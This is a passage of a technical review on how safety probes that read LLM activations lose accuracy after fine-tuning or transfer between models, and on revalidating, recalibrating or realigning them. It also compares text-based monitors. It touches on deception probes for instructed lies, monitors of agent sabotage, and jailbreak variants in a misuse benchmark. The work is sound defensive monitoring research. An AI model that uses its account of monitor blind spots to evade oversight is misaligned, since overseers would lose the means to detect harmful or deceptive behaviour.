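The recall figures are also imprecise. Duan's test sets held at most about 150 harmless prompts per probe, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm. The threshold therefore depends on one or two harmless prompts with unusually high scores. Taking the median over 630 cases reduces this noise but cannot remove it, because those cases reuse the same test prompts.

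### Revalidation step by step

To revalidate a probe properly, a developer has to measure both its ranking and its behaviour at the threshold in use:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts that played no part in training the probe or setting its threshold. If the probe judges requests, the old labels remain valid, because a harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it. A probe that judges the model's answers needs new labels, because the updated model writes new answers.
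2. Run the prompts through the updated model in the format that the service uses. Take the activations from the same layer and tokens as before, and apply the old weights and threshold.
3. Count the share of harmful prompts and the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags, and compare both with the old model's figures.
4. Compute AUROC from the same scores. If the flag rates have changed but AUROC has not, the probe needs a new threshold. If AUROC has fallen, the probe needs realignment or refitting.

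The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as their number. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of probes that detect jailbreaks, warns that a threshold keeps its false-positive rate only on traffic similar to the data used to set it, and that curated instruction datasets can differ substantially from real chatbot traffic.

An update can also raise a monitor's false-positive rate much more on one kind of harmless prompt than on another. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini, the frozen probe's false-positive rate rose by only 17% on the harmless prompts of WildGuardMix. It rose to 2.2 times its earlier level on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. A developer who checked only the first set would have approved the monitor, so a revalidation set should include harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

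### How many examples revalidation needs

The number of prompts depends on the size of the change that the developer wants to detect. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the changed rate, a standard approximation is

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The two square roots measure how much the result would vary by chance under the old and new rates.

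For a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1², or about 86 harmful prompts. For a rise in false positives from 1% to 2%, it gives (1.96 × 0.0995 + 0.84 × 0.14)² / 0.01², or about 980 harmless prompts. The harmless set must be much larger because the change is only one percentage point.

| Change to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Recall from 90% to 70% | 24 harmful |
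| Recall from 90% to 80% | 86 harmful |
| Recall from 90% to 85% | 316 harmful |
| False positives from 1% to 2% | 980 harmless |
| False positives from 1% to 1.5% | 3,540 harmless |
| False positives from 0.1% to 0.2% | 9,910 harmless |

The developer would expect an unchanged probe to catch about 77 of 86 harmful prompts, and would treat 71 or fewer as evidence that the detection rate had fallen. On 980 harmless prompts, the developer would expect about 10 false alarms, and would treat 16 or more as evidence that the false-alarm rate had risen.

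The formula assumes the developer knows the old rates exactly. If the old rates come from a separate sample of the same size, each sample needs about 200 harmful prompts or 2,320 harmless ones. Running the same prompts through both models avoids most of this increase, because the comparison then depends only on prompts whose verdict changed.

These numbers also apply only to the average over all harmful prompts. A probe could stop detecting one type of harm, such as requests about weapons, while the average barely changes. To detect a ten-point fall in each of ten categories, a developer needs about 86 prompts per category. Someone who tests 20 working monitors at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm per round on each of the two rates.

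*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a related rule for estimating a false-positive rate: n ≈ 4/(r²p), where n is the number of harmless examples, p is the rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Estimating a 1% rate to within half its value, from 0.5% to 1.5%, takes 1,600 harmless examples. Estimating a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision takes 16,000.

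### Checks that need only harmless prompts

Harmless prompts are easier to collect than harmful ones, and they are enough to detect a change in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim compared several checks that use harmless prompts across 156 combinations of update and layer. They counted a probe as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. The simplest check ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counted how many had probe scores that reached the old threshold.

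Another check used only the mean and standard deviation of the scores for harmless examples before and after the update. It treated both sets of scores as normal distributions and calculated what fraction of each lay above the threshold. It raised an alarm if one fraction was at least twice the other.

| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, with Duan's limits | 1.9% | 100% |
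| Direct count at the old threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Estimate from mean and standard deviation | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| General test for any change in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raised too many alarms because it responds to any change in the distribution, including changes far below the threshold. The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage because the updates changed the scores but not their order. The rule is still useful when the order changes, as it did in the fine-tuning tests by Bakker and Louizos.

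None of the checks on harmless prompts can detect an update that lowers only the scores on harmful prompts. In the first example above, the scores on harmless prompts do not change, but the probe loses half its recall. The developer therefore still needs some labelled harmful prompts.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

A developer with many monitors and many customized models might want to test the most likely failures first. Duan trained a predictor to rank them by estimating how far AUROC will fall, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs include the model, the type of update, the monitored property, the layer, the probe's accuracy on the original model, and geometric measures such as the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations.

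A lookup table can capture much of the pattern. One table predicts the average past loss for the same update, layer and monitored property. Duan therefore compared the best predictor with the best of eight such tables, holding out each part of the data in turn for testing. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

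| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitored property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had defined success as a gain of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests, and the predictor achieved that gain in three. Its gain was largest when a whole family of updates, such as QLoRA, was new to it. Its gain was smallest on a new model, but the study included only two models, so the predictor had to generalize from a single one. If a developer can recheck 30% of the probes, choosing them by the predictor's ranking catches up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives do.

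The comparison slightly favours the predictor, because Duan chose the best predictor from up to 16 combinations of method and inputs but the best table from only eight. That could account for some of the smaller gains. Most of the predictor's accuracy came from basic facts about the case. Given only the model, update, property and layer, it reached a correlation of 0.669, compared with 0.703 when it used every input.

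Duan calls the predictor "triage, not certification". Its average error was about 0.024, as large as the harmfulness probe's median loss and half the size of a big drop, so a low predicted loss does not show that a particular probe is safe. The predictor also uses no measurements from the updated model, so two training runs of the same type would get the same prediction for a given probe, even if only one of them broke it. And because it estimates changes in AUROC, it would not catch the threshold shifts that Shire and Kim found.

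### Setting a new threshold

When an update has shifted the probe's scores but kept their order, the developer can keep the probe and change only the threshold, which requires no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of the prompts reached it. In nine tests, the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

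Those averages come from 1,000 random splits of the prompts, and a single reset is less precise. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so the true rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the recall. Before Mistral-7B became a chat model, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. Afterward, the frozen probe caught 79.1%, but only because the old threshold now let it flag 15% of harmless prompts. Once the threshold was reset so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, recall was 35.1%, lower than before the update. In most of the other tests, recall stayed close to its old level or rose.

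A developer without stored harmless prompts could use live traffic instead, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags the same share of requests as before. Shire and Kim found that this worked while the share of harmful requests stayed at 1%, but weakened the monitor when that share rose to 5%. Harmful requests then took up more of the fixed quota of flags, which pushed the threshold up, and recall on Aegis 2.0 fell to between 20% and 23%.

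Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, goes further and recalibrates the whole range of scores at each release. The method uses only harmless examples to map raw scores to false-positive rates, then puts the result on a fixed scale. A calibrated score of 0.3 then always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate, so other software can keep the same cut-offs when the model changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, a 1% target produced an actual rate of 1.02% on new transactions. The test covered one fixed detector and did not compare a language model before and after an update.

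### How realignment works

If the update has mixed up the order of the scores, a new threshold cannot help, but the developer can try realignment. Realignment fits the map M·x_new + c to pairs of activations that the old and new models compute for the same texts.

No labels are needed because the old probe already separates harmful from harmless activations, and the pairs show how the update moved them. One map works for every probe that reads the same layer. However, the developer must be able to run the old model or have saved its activations for the chosen texts.

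For Qwen2.5-7B, M has 3,584 rows and columns, or about 12.8 million entries, so an unrestricted fit on a few thousand texts could match accidental patterns. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalizing large entries, and the Procrustes method does so by restricting M to rotating or reflecting the activations. Duan does not specify the fitting method, but did test a random rotation and a map fitted to mismatched pairs of texts as controls. Both made the probes much worse, so the benefit comes from the true correspondence between the models.

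### The repair ladder

Duan ranked the possible repairs from least to most effort: do nothing, realign without labels, recalibrate the scores, fit a small classifier with a few labels, and retrain the probe in full. Duan then assigned each stale probe the lowest-effort option that recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or raised its AUROC above 0.70.

Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and realignment was enough for all of the other 111. The personal-data probe needed repair in 51 of its 54 cases. Its AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment raised it to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. The harmfulness probe needed repair in 27 cases, and realignment raised its AUROC to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 on the original model.

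Repair succeeded in all 111 cases, but the criterion for success was lenient. A probe whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired at 0.90, although Duan defines a loss of 0.05 as a big drop. If the scores are normally distributed, that probe's recall at 1% false positives would have fallen from about 50% to 19% and recovered only to 30%. The figures for personal data and harmfulness are much better than the criterion requires, so they are stronger evidence than the count of 111. But the 216 cases cover only three kinds of fine-tuning on the same two models, and many differ only in the layer or the training sample.

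The result also provides little evidence about the options that take more work, because no case got far enough to test them. Recalibration could hardly have succeeded anyway, since success was measured by AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Recalibration usually stretches or shifts scores without changing that order. In a deployed monitor, where the threshold matters, simply resetting it may be enough and takes less work than realignment.

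Shire and Kim tested realignment at the old threshold and found it unreliable. They applied it to 27 updates, including nine LoRA runs, none of which had made the frozen probe stale by Duan's criteria. The false-positive rate ended up too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 updates with ridge regression and in 13 with the Procrustes method. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore set a new threshold afterwards and revalidate the result.

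When the model changes more substantially, realignment may also fall short of refitting. *Fighting the Drift* (Shire and Kim) found that on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one. But in some cases the improvement levelled off below the refitted probe's performance, or the realigned probe did worse than the frozen one. A developer needs labelled examples to detect such cases, and with enough of them can refit the probe directly.

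## Can a probe trained on one model work on an unrelated one?

A probe can keep most of its accuracy on an unrelated model if the developer first converts both models' activations into common coordinates. In tests on open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, some transferred safety probes did almost as well as probes trained on the new model, while others did little better than guessing. The developer doesn't need labelled examples from the new model for the conversion, but does need them to check whether the probe still works.

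### Learned maps between models

Realignment, described in the previous section, fits a map between two versions of one model. A map between unrelated models also has to convert between different widths, and the developer has to decide which layer of the new model corresponds to the layer the probe reads. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) trained a map for a single pair of layers and used it to transfer interventions that change a model's behaviour by altering its activations.

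Bakker and Louizos describe ACT-ViT, a hallucination detector by Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), as one shared network trained on labelled activations from several language models, with a separate linear adapter for each model. The adapter converts that model's activations into the shared network's input format, so a new model needs a new adapter.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train the choice of layers as well. Their method, MATCHA, takes the new model's activations x₁ to x_L at the last token of a prompt, one vector per layer, and estimates what the old model's layer ℓ would have contained:

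estimate for old layer ℓ = f(α_ℓ1·x₁ + α_ℓ2·x₂ + … + α_ℓL·x_L)

The weights α are positive, add up to 1 and vary with the prompt. The function f is a small network, shared by all layers, that converts from the new model's width to the old one's. The developer then applies the old probe to the estimate.

Sudakov and colleagues trained such maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used unlabelled prompts from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 conversations. The two models' layers corresponded roughly in order of depth, but the map for each old layer used several neighbouring layers of the new model and was less accurate when limited to one.

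They then transferred probes that detect hallucinated answers to trivia questions. Average AUROC was 0.683 between models of similar size, 0.658 when the new model was larger than the old one, and 0.693 when it was smaller. Pairing layers at the same relative depth instead gave 0.646 to 0.664. These results compare only different kinds of map, so they do not show how much less accurate a transferred probe is than one trained on the new model. The AUROCs are also low for a monitor. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.69 corresponds to a recall of about 5% at a 1% false-positive rate.

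### Describing a prompt by its angles to anchors

The second approach, relative representations, describes each example by its similarity to each of a fixed set of anchors, without fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*.

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector, g(x), and measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor:

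rᵢ(x) = arccos[ g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ]

Here aᵢ is the i-th anchor and ‖g(x)‖ is the length of the vector g(x). With k anchors, every example becomes a list of k angles, regardless of the model's width or depth. For Llama-3.1-8B, g(x) has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, and 600 anchors reduce it to 600 angles.

The angles between activations don't depend on a model's arbitrary axes. If a matrix Q rotates all of the activations, then g(x)Q·g(a)Q = g(x)·g(a), and the lengths stay the same, so no angle changes. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the angles either. But adding the same vector to every activation does, and two models may also differ in which texts they represent as similar, so the method works only to the extent that unrelated models arrange texts in similar ways.

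To build an anchored probe, the developer fits an ordinary linear classifier to these angles, using labelled examples from the first model, and then freezes it. To use the probe on a second model, the developer runs the anchors through that model once and stores their activations. This requires no labels or further training.

### An example with three anchors

Suppose model A has two activations and model B has three. The anchors are a request for a phishing email, a question about network security and a cake recipe. A user asks for a fake bank login page.

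| Text | Activations in A | Activations in B | Angle to the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 30° |
| Network security | (0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 60° |
| Cake recipe | (−1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) | 150° |
| User's prompt | (0.87, 0.5) | (0, 1, 1.73) | |

An ordinary probe for model A has two weights, so it cannot score model B's three activations. But the angles are the same in both models. If an anchored probe subtracts the angle to the phishing email from the angle to the cake recipe, the prompt scores 150 − 30 = 120 in both, and a threshold of zero flags the prompt each time.

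Real models preserve angles only approximately. If a third model put the prompt 50° from the phishing email and 120° from the cake recipe, the score would fall to 70 and the probe would still flag it. If the angles were 100° and 80°, the score would be −20 and the probe would miss it.

Bakker and Louizos tested how much of this arrangement models share by trying to match 600 anchors in one model to the same anchors in another, using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Matching worked much better within model families than across them. On one safety dataset, they correctly matched 46.8% of the anchors within a family and 5.3% across families.

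### Tests within a pool of models

Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama, three Qwen and one Mistral. Each model served in turn as the new model, and the other five supplied the probes. The researchers tested three kinds of task:

- **Trivia.** Just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, one probe predicts which option the model will choose and another predicts which option is correct. The questions come from three datasets, each with two-choice and four-choice versions.
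- **Safety.** Each model answers 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, which contains real user conversations. Llama Guard labels the answers as safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label from the activations for the answer.
- **Maths.** After 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final result will be correct. Several of the six models solved too few problems for this test, so it used a separate pool of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B.

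The trivia and maths tests used 300 anchors, and the safety tests used 600. The researchers report two figures for each transfer. The first averages the probes from all the other models. The second uses a screened probe, the one that did best on labelled data from the remaining models in the pool. The screening uses no labels from the new model.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Transferred, average | Transferred, screened |
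|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own trivia answer | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| Correct trivia answer | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

On the same model, a probe that used angles instead of activations performed only slightly worse, and on maths it performed better. Transferring the probe to a new model lowered performance more, especially on safety. On maths, however, the transferred probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model.

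### What "85% preserved" means

Bakker and Louizos report that transfer preserves 85% of the AUROC above chance on the safety datasets. Guessing gives 0.5, so they subtract 0.5 from every score. On BeaverTails, the screened probe keeps 0.364 of the 0.449 that an anchored probe achieves on its own model, or 81%. On Toxic-chat, it keeps 0.336 of 0.375, or 90%. Averaged across the two datasets, it keeps 0.350 of 0.412, or 85.0%.

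The figure depends on screening, without which the same calculation gives about 76%. It is also measured against the anchored probe. Compared with an ordinary probe trained on the new model, the screened probe keeps about 82%.

Losses are larger when the false-positive rate is fixed. At a rate of 10%, an anchored probe on its own model caught 82.0% of the unsafe BeaverTails answers, while the screened transferred probe caught 63.5%. The share of unsafe answers missed roughly doubled, from 18.0% to 36.5%. On Toxic-chat, the share caught fell from 65.9% to 53.0%. Most services would need a false-positive rate far below 10%.

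The safety test sets are too small to provide much evidence about stricter limits. Each contained 200 answers, and on BeaverTails the six models gave unsafe answers only 2.0% to 12.2% of the time, so a test set could include as few as four unsafe answers. The screened BeaverTails result has a standard error of 0.046 over three runs.

Scores also varied widely between pairs of models. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429, worse than guessing. Safety probes averaged 0.849 when moved within a model family, only slightly better than the 0.808 they averaged between families. Matching the models by size made no difference.

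Probes transfer poorly to some models, whichever model they were trained on. On the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, the five probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.464, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of these questions correctly, and random guessing would get about 50%. Across all 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, probes transferred better to models that answered more questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

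### Models from outside the pool

Bakker and Louizos tested transfer to unfamiliar model families by fixing their choice of probes and then applying them to three newer models. The trivia probes worked as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.902 to 0.944 for predicting the correct answer. The safety and maths results varied much more.

| New model | Task | Probe trained on the new model | Transferred probe | Share above chance kept |
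|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 | 95% |
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 0.951 | 0.792 | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 0.856 | 0.630 | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.575 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Maths | 0.787 | 0.524 | 8% |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to only 1.5% of those prompts, about three in a test set of 200, and its score of 0.575 has a standard error of 0.126. One of the three OLMo test sets contained no unsafe answers. But the rarity of unsafe answers cannot explain all of the drop in performance, because about 12% of Gemma's answers to Toxic-chat prompts were unsafe and the transferred probe still lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. That result also varied considerably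 between runs, with a standard error of 0.114.

The maths failure is much clearer because it was measured on 500 problems, with a standard error of 0.005. A linear probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B can predict whether the model's solution will be correct, so the model does represent this information, but the rule learned on the other four models does not detect it.

GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may contribute to the weaker transfer, but the model differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the cause. Trivia probes did transfer to it, with an AUROC of 0.944, so success on one task does not show that a probe for another task will transfer to the same model.

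### When the data change too

A developer who trains a probe on a public dataset will use it on different traffic, so a change of model usually comes with a change of data. When Bakker and Louizos moved safety probes from BeaverTails on one model to Toxic-chat on another, the screened AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.796 in the opposite direction. The lower score is more relevant to deployment because it measures a move from curated prompts to real conversations.

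Much of that loss comes from the change of dataset. On the same model, an ordinary probe moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat scored 0.727, and an anchored one scored 0.702. The Toxic-chat examples were somewhat further from the nearest BeaverTails anchors, so the researchers drew half the anchors from each dataset. This raised recall in the weak direction but did not improve AUROC overall.

Transferred probes were less affected by a change in the prompt's wording. When the researchers shortened the instructions around the trivia questions, ordinary probes' scores fell by 0.111 on the model they were trained on, while the screened transferred probes' scores changed by only about 0.011. The researchers tentatively suggest that a probe's most fragile features may be useless on other models, so a transferred probe loses less when those features fail.

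### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

Transferring a probe from a small model to a large one could save the most money, because running the large model on thousands of training examples is expensive. Bakker and Louizos tested this kind of transfer on three Llama models, using probes that predict the correct answer to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Probe trained on | Used on 1B | Used on 8B | Used on 70B |
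|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, almost as high as the probe trained on the large model itself. It scored far higher there than on the model it was trained on, probably because the large model has learned more of the answers and so represents them more clearly. Probes trained on larger models performed close to chance on the smallest model.

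All three models belong to one family, and the task is trivia, on which probes also transferred well to other families. A developer therefore cannot assume that a safety probe would also transfer.

### Anchored probes after fine-tuning

Anchors may also protect a probe when its own model is updated. In the test mentioned earlier, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals and compared anchored probes with the ordinary ones that lost accuracy on XSTest. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC over four updates of each model, made with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples.

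| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probe was the most stable in every setting. But much of its advantage may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors, since the one-layer anchored probe did worse than the ordinary one in all four settings on the 7-billion-parameter model. An ordinary probe that uses the same six layers would separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

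The ordinary probes may also have been unusually vulnerable because they read only the last token of the prompt, where Shire and Kim saw an unchanged probe lose the most accuracy. A developer whose probe averages over all tokens may have less to gain.

Running the anchors through the updated model again, so that they and the new prompts come from the same version, brought no consistent benefit for the six-layer probe and sometimes made results worse. On Qwen2.5-3B, after LoRA with 512 examples, it increased the loss from 0.036 to 0.065. The stored anchor activations would be useless for an unrelated model, but they remain usable after this kind of update because fine-tuning leaves the model's axes largely in place.

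### A deception probe moved between families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) applied the same idea to lying in a smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini, which have 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Nyoma asked each model about 24 facts, once plainly and once with instructions to play a role in which the true answer was wrong. The probes used similarities to 48 neutral anchor prompts at a single layer.

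Probes moved from one model family to another separated lies from honest answers with an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was 0.821 when the instructions also differed, with the new model lying as part of a bluffing game. The second test makes it less likely that the probes merely recognised the wording of the role-play.

However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the plain questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting length. Nyoma checked this by padding the honest prompts with filler. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained strong, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, but performance on the pairings with Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe rated almost every honest answer as more likely to be a lie than the actual lies.

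The padding may have caused this result, because it changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, and Nyoma treats the question as unresolved. The abstract gives the average of 0.933 without this result. The better-supported finding is therefore transfer between two small models on 24 facts, using lies the models were instructed to tell.

### Signals in the first token's probabilities

Some signals are comparable between models without any conversion of activations. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, use the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Their method, LADE, works in four steps:

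1. Run 253 harmful prompts and the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts of XSTest through one reference model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Keep the 500 tokens whose average probability differs most between the two sets. They include openings such as "Sorry", but also many less obvious tokens that the model would rarely choose.
2. Find the matching tokens in the new model's vocabulary by converting each one to text and splitting that text with the new tokenizer. If several tokens end up with the same match, reduce the weight of the duplicates.
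3. Run the harmful prompts through the new model and record its probabilities for the chosen tokens, scaled to add up to 1. These serve as reference points.
4. For each user request, compute the average distance to the five nearest reference points, and block the request if it is closer than a threshold. The threshold is set so that about 90% of the harmful reference prompts fall within it.

The reference prompts work much like anchors, since each new model processes them once. They are labeled, but the labels are on requests, so they stay valid for the new model.

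Lee and colleagues used the same tokens, prompts and settings on eight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On six of the eight, LADE had a better average than the four other defences, based on harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused. They also tried each of six models as the reference for the others and report consistently high accuracy.

The method has narrower uses than a probe. It makes a single decision before the answer begins, so it cannot detect anything harmful the model produces later in the answer. It also relies on safety training having taught the model to respond differently to harmful requests, so an update that weakens this training could weaken the monitor too.

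### Transfer does not remove the need to validate

A developer can transfer a probe to a new model without labels, but needs labelled answers from that model to measure how well the probe works. On Toxic-chat, the same transfer procedure gave an AUROC of 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B.

Bakker and Louizos suggest screening probes as a partial solution. A developer with labelled data for several models can test each probe on the other models and choose the one that transfers best. Within the six-model pool, this raised average AUROC from 0.811 to 0.864 on BeaverTails and from 0.816 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat.

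But screening tests only the probe, so a probe that passes can still do badly on a new model. Every transferred score in the table for OLMo, Gemma and GPT-OSS comes from a probe that had passed screening, and some of those scores are close to guessing. Screening also can't help when all the candidates fail, as they did on Llama-3.2-3B. And it requires labelled data for several models, which a developer monitoring a single model may not have.

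Bakker and Louizos looked for a reliable way to predict, without labels, when a probe will fail to transfer. They tested whether probes transferred better between models that arranged the safety anchors more similarly. The rank correlation was only 0.146, with a 95% interval that included zero. On trivia, the new model's accuracy predicted transfer very well, but measuring accuracy requires labelled questions, and it is a poor guide to how well safety probes transfer. Safety probes transferred badly to Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B, even though trivia probes transferred well to both.

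The threshold also needs checking, because the typical size of the angles seems to differ between models. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear safety probe with a small neural network, transfer averaged only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Rescaling the angles with the new model's own anchors raised these scores to 0.765 and 0.780. Such rescaling barely affects how a linear probe ranks inputs, but it may change how many the probe flags, so the developer should reset the threshold after a transfer.

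How much work a developer saves by transferring a probe therefore depends on whether the probe judges requests or answers. If it judges requests, the developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and train a new probe, so transfer saves little beyond computing time. If it judges answers, someone has to label the new model's answers, and harmful ones can be rare. On BeaverTails, 1% of OLMo-3-7B's answers were harmful. At that rate, it would take about 8,600 answers to find the 86 harmful examples needed to detect a ten-point fall in recall.

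A developer could get labels more easily from Llama Guard, which labelled every answer in the safety tests and could label the new model's answers too. A developer who trusts those labels enough to train a probe can also use them to validate a transferred probe or train a replacement. The check would then measure agreement with Llama Guard, so it would not detect Llama Guard's own mistakes.

A rough check of a probe takes far fewer labels than a precise one. With 20 harmful and 200 harmless examples, a measured AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.055 by a common approximation. That is precise enough to distinguish a probe at 0.85 from one at 0.58, but not from one at 0.80. A developer could use a transferred probe that passes this check as a temporary monitor for a newly released model while collecting enough labels to validate it properly or replace it.

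## Can a monitor that reads only text do the job?

A text monitor can usually replace a probe for detecting harmful requests. In 2026 tests on open-weight models, text classifiers detected them about as accurately as probes did. Prompted language models also came close to probes on AUROC at detecting sabotage by AI agents, though they caught fewer cases at a strict false-positive rate. But a text monitor cannot detect a lie when the same words would be honest from a different model. It also doesn't need refitting for each model, but a change of model can still make it less accurate.

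### The case for text monitors

A text monitor works on a new model from the first day. It also works on models whose activations the developer cannot see, such as those rented from another company. One monitor can serve every model a company runs, so each newly labelled example helps protect them all. A developer with ten separate probes must refit all ten to get the same benefit.

The developer can also replace the language model inside a prompted monitor with a better one. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used a benchmark called BELLS to test how much this matters. They gave six general models a one-line instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and compared these models with five specialised products.

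The benchmark has 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, with the harmful ones spread over 11 categories. It also has more than 5,000 jailbreak versions, which hide a request in an encoding such as Base64, wrap it in a story, or use another model to rewrite it until it gets through. The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to detecting direct requests, a quarter to detecting jailbreaks, and half to avoiding false positives. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0.5.

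| Monitor | Direct requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | False positives | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
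| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The paper's table labels the two detection columns the other way round, apparently by mistake, since its breakdown by category shows that LLM Guard caught almost no direct requests. The BELLS score is the same either way.

All six general models scored higher than all five products. The comparison is less fair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which look for jailbreak patterns rather than harm in general. NeMo is a fairer test because it uses GPT-3.5 with a more elaborate prompt. It caught nearly as much as GPT-4 but flagged 12 times as many benign prompts, which supports the view that the underlying model matters more than the prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4 only on direct requests, and it caught an average of about 63% across the categories, compared with 85% for GPT-4.

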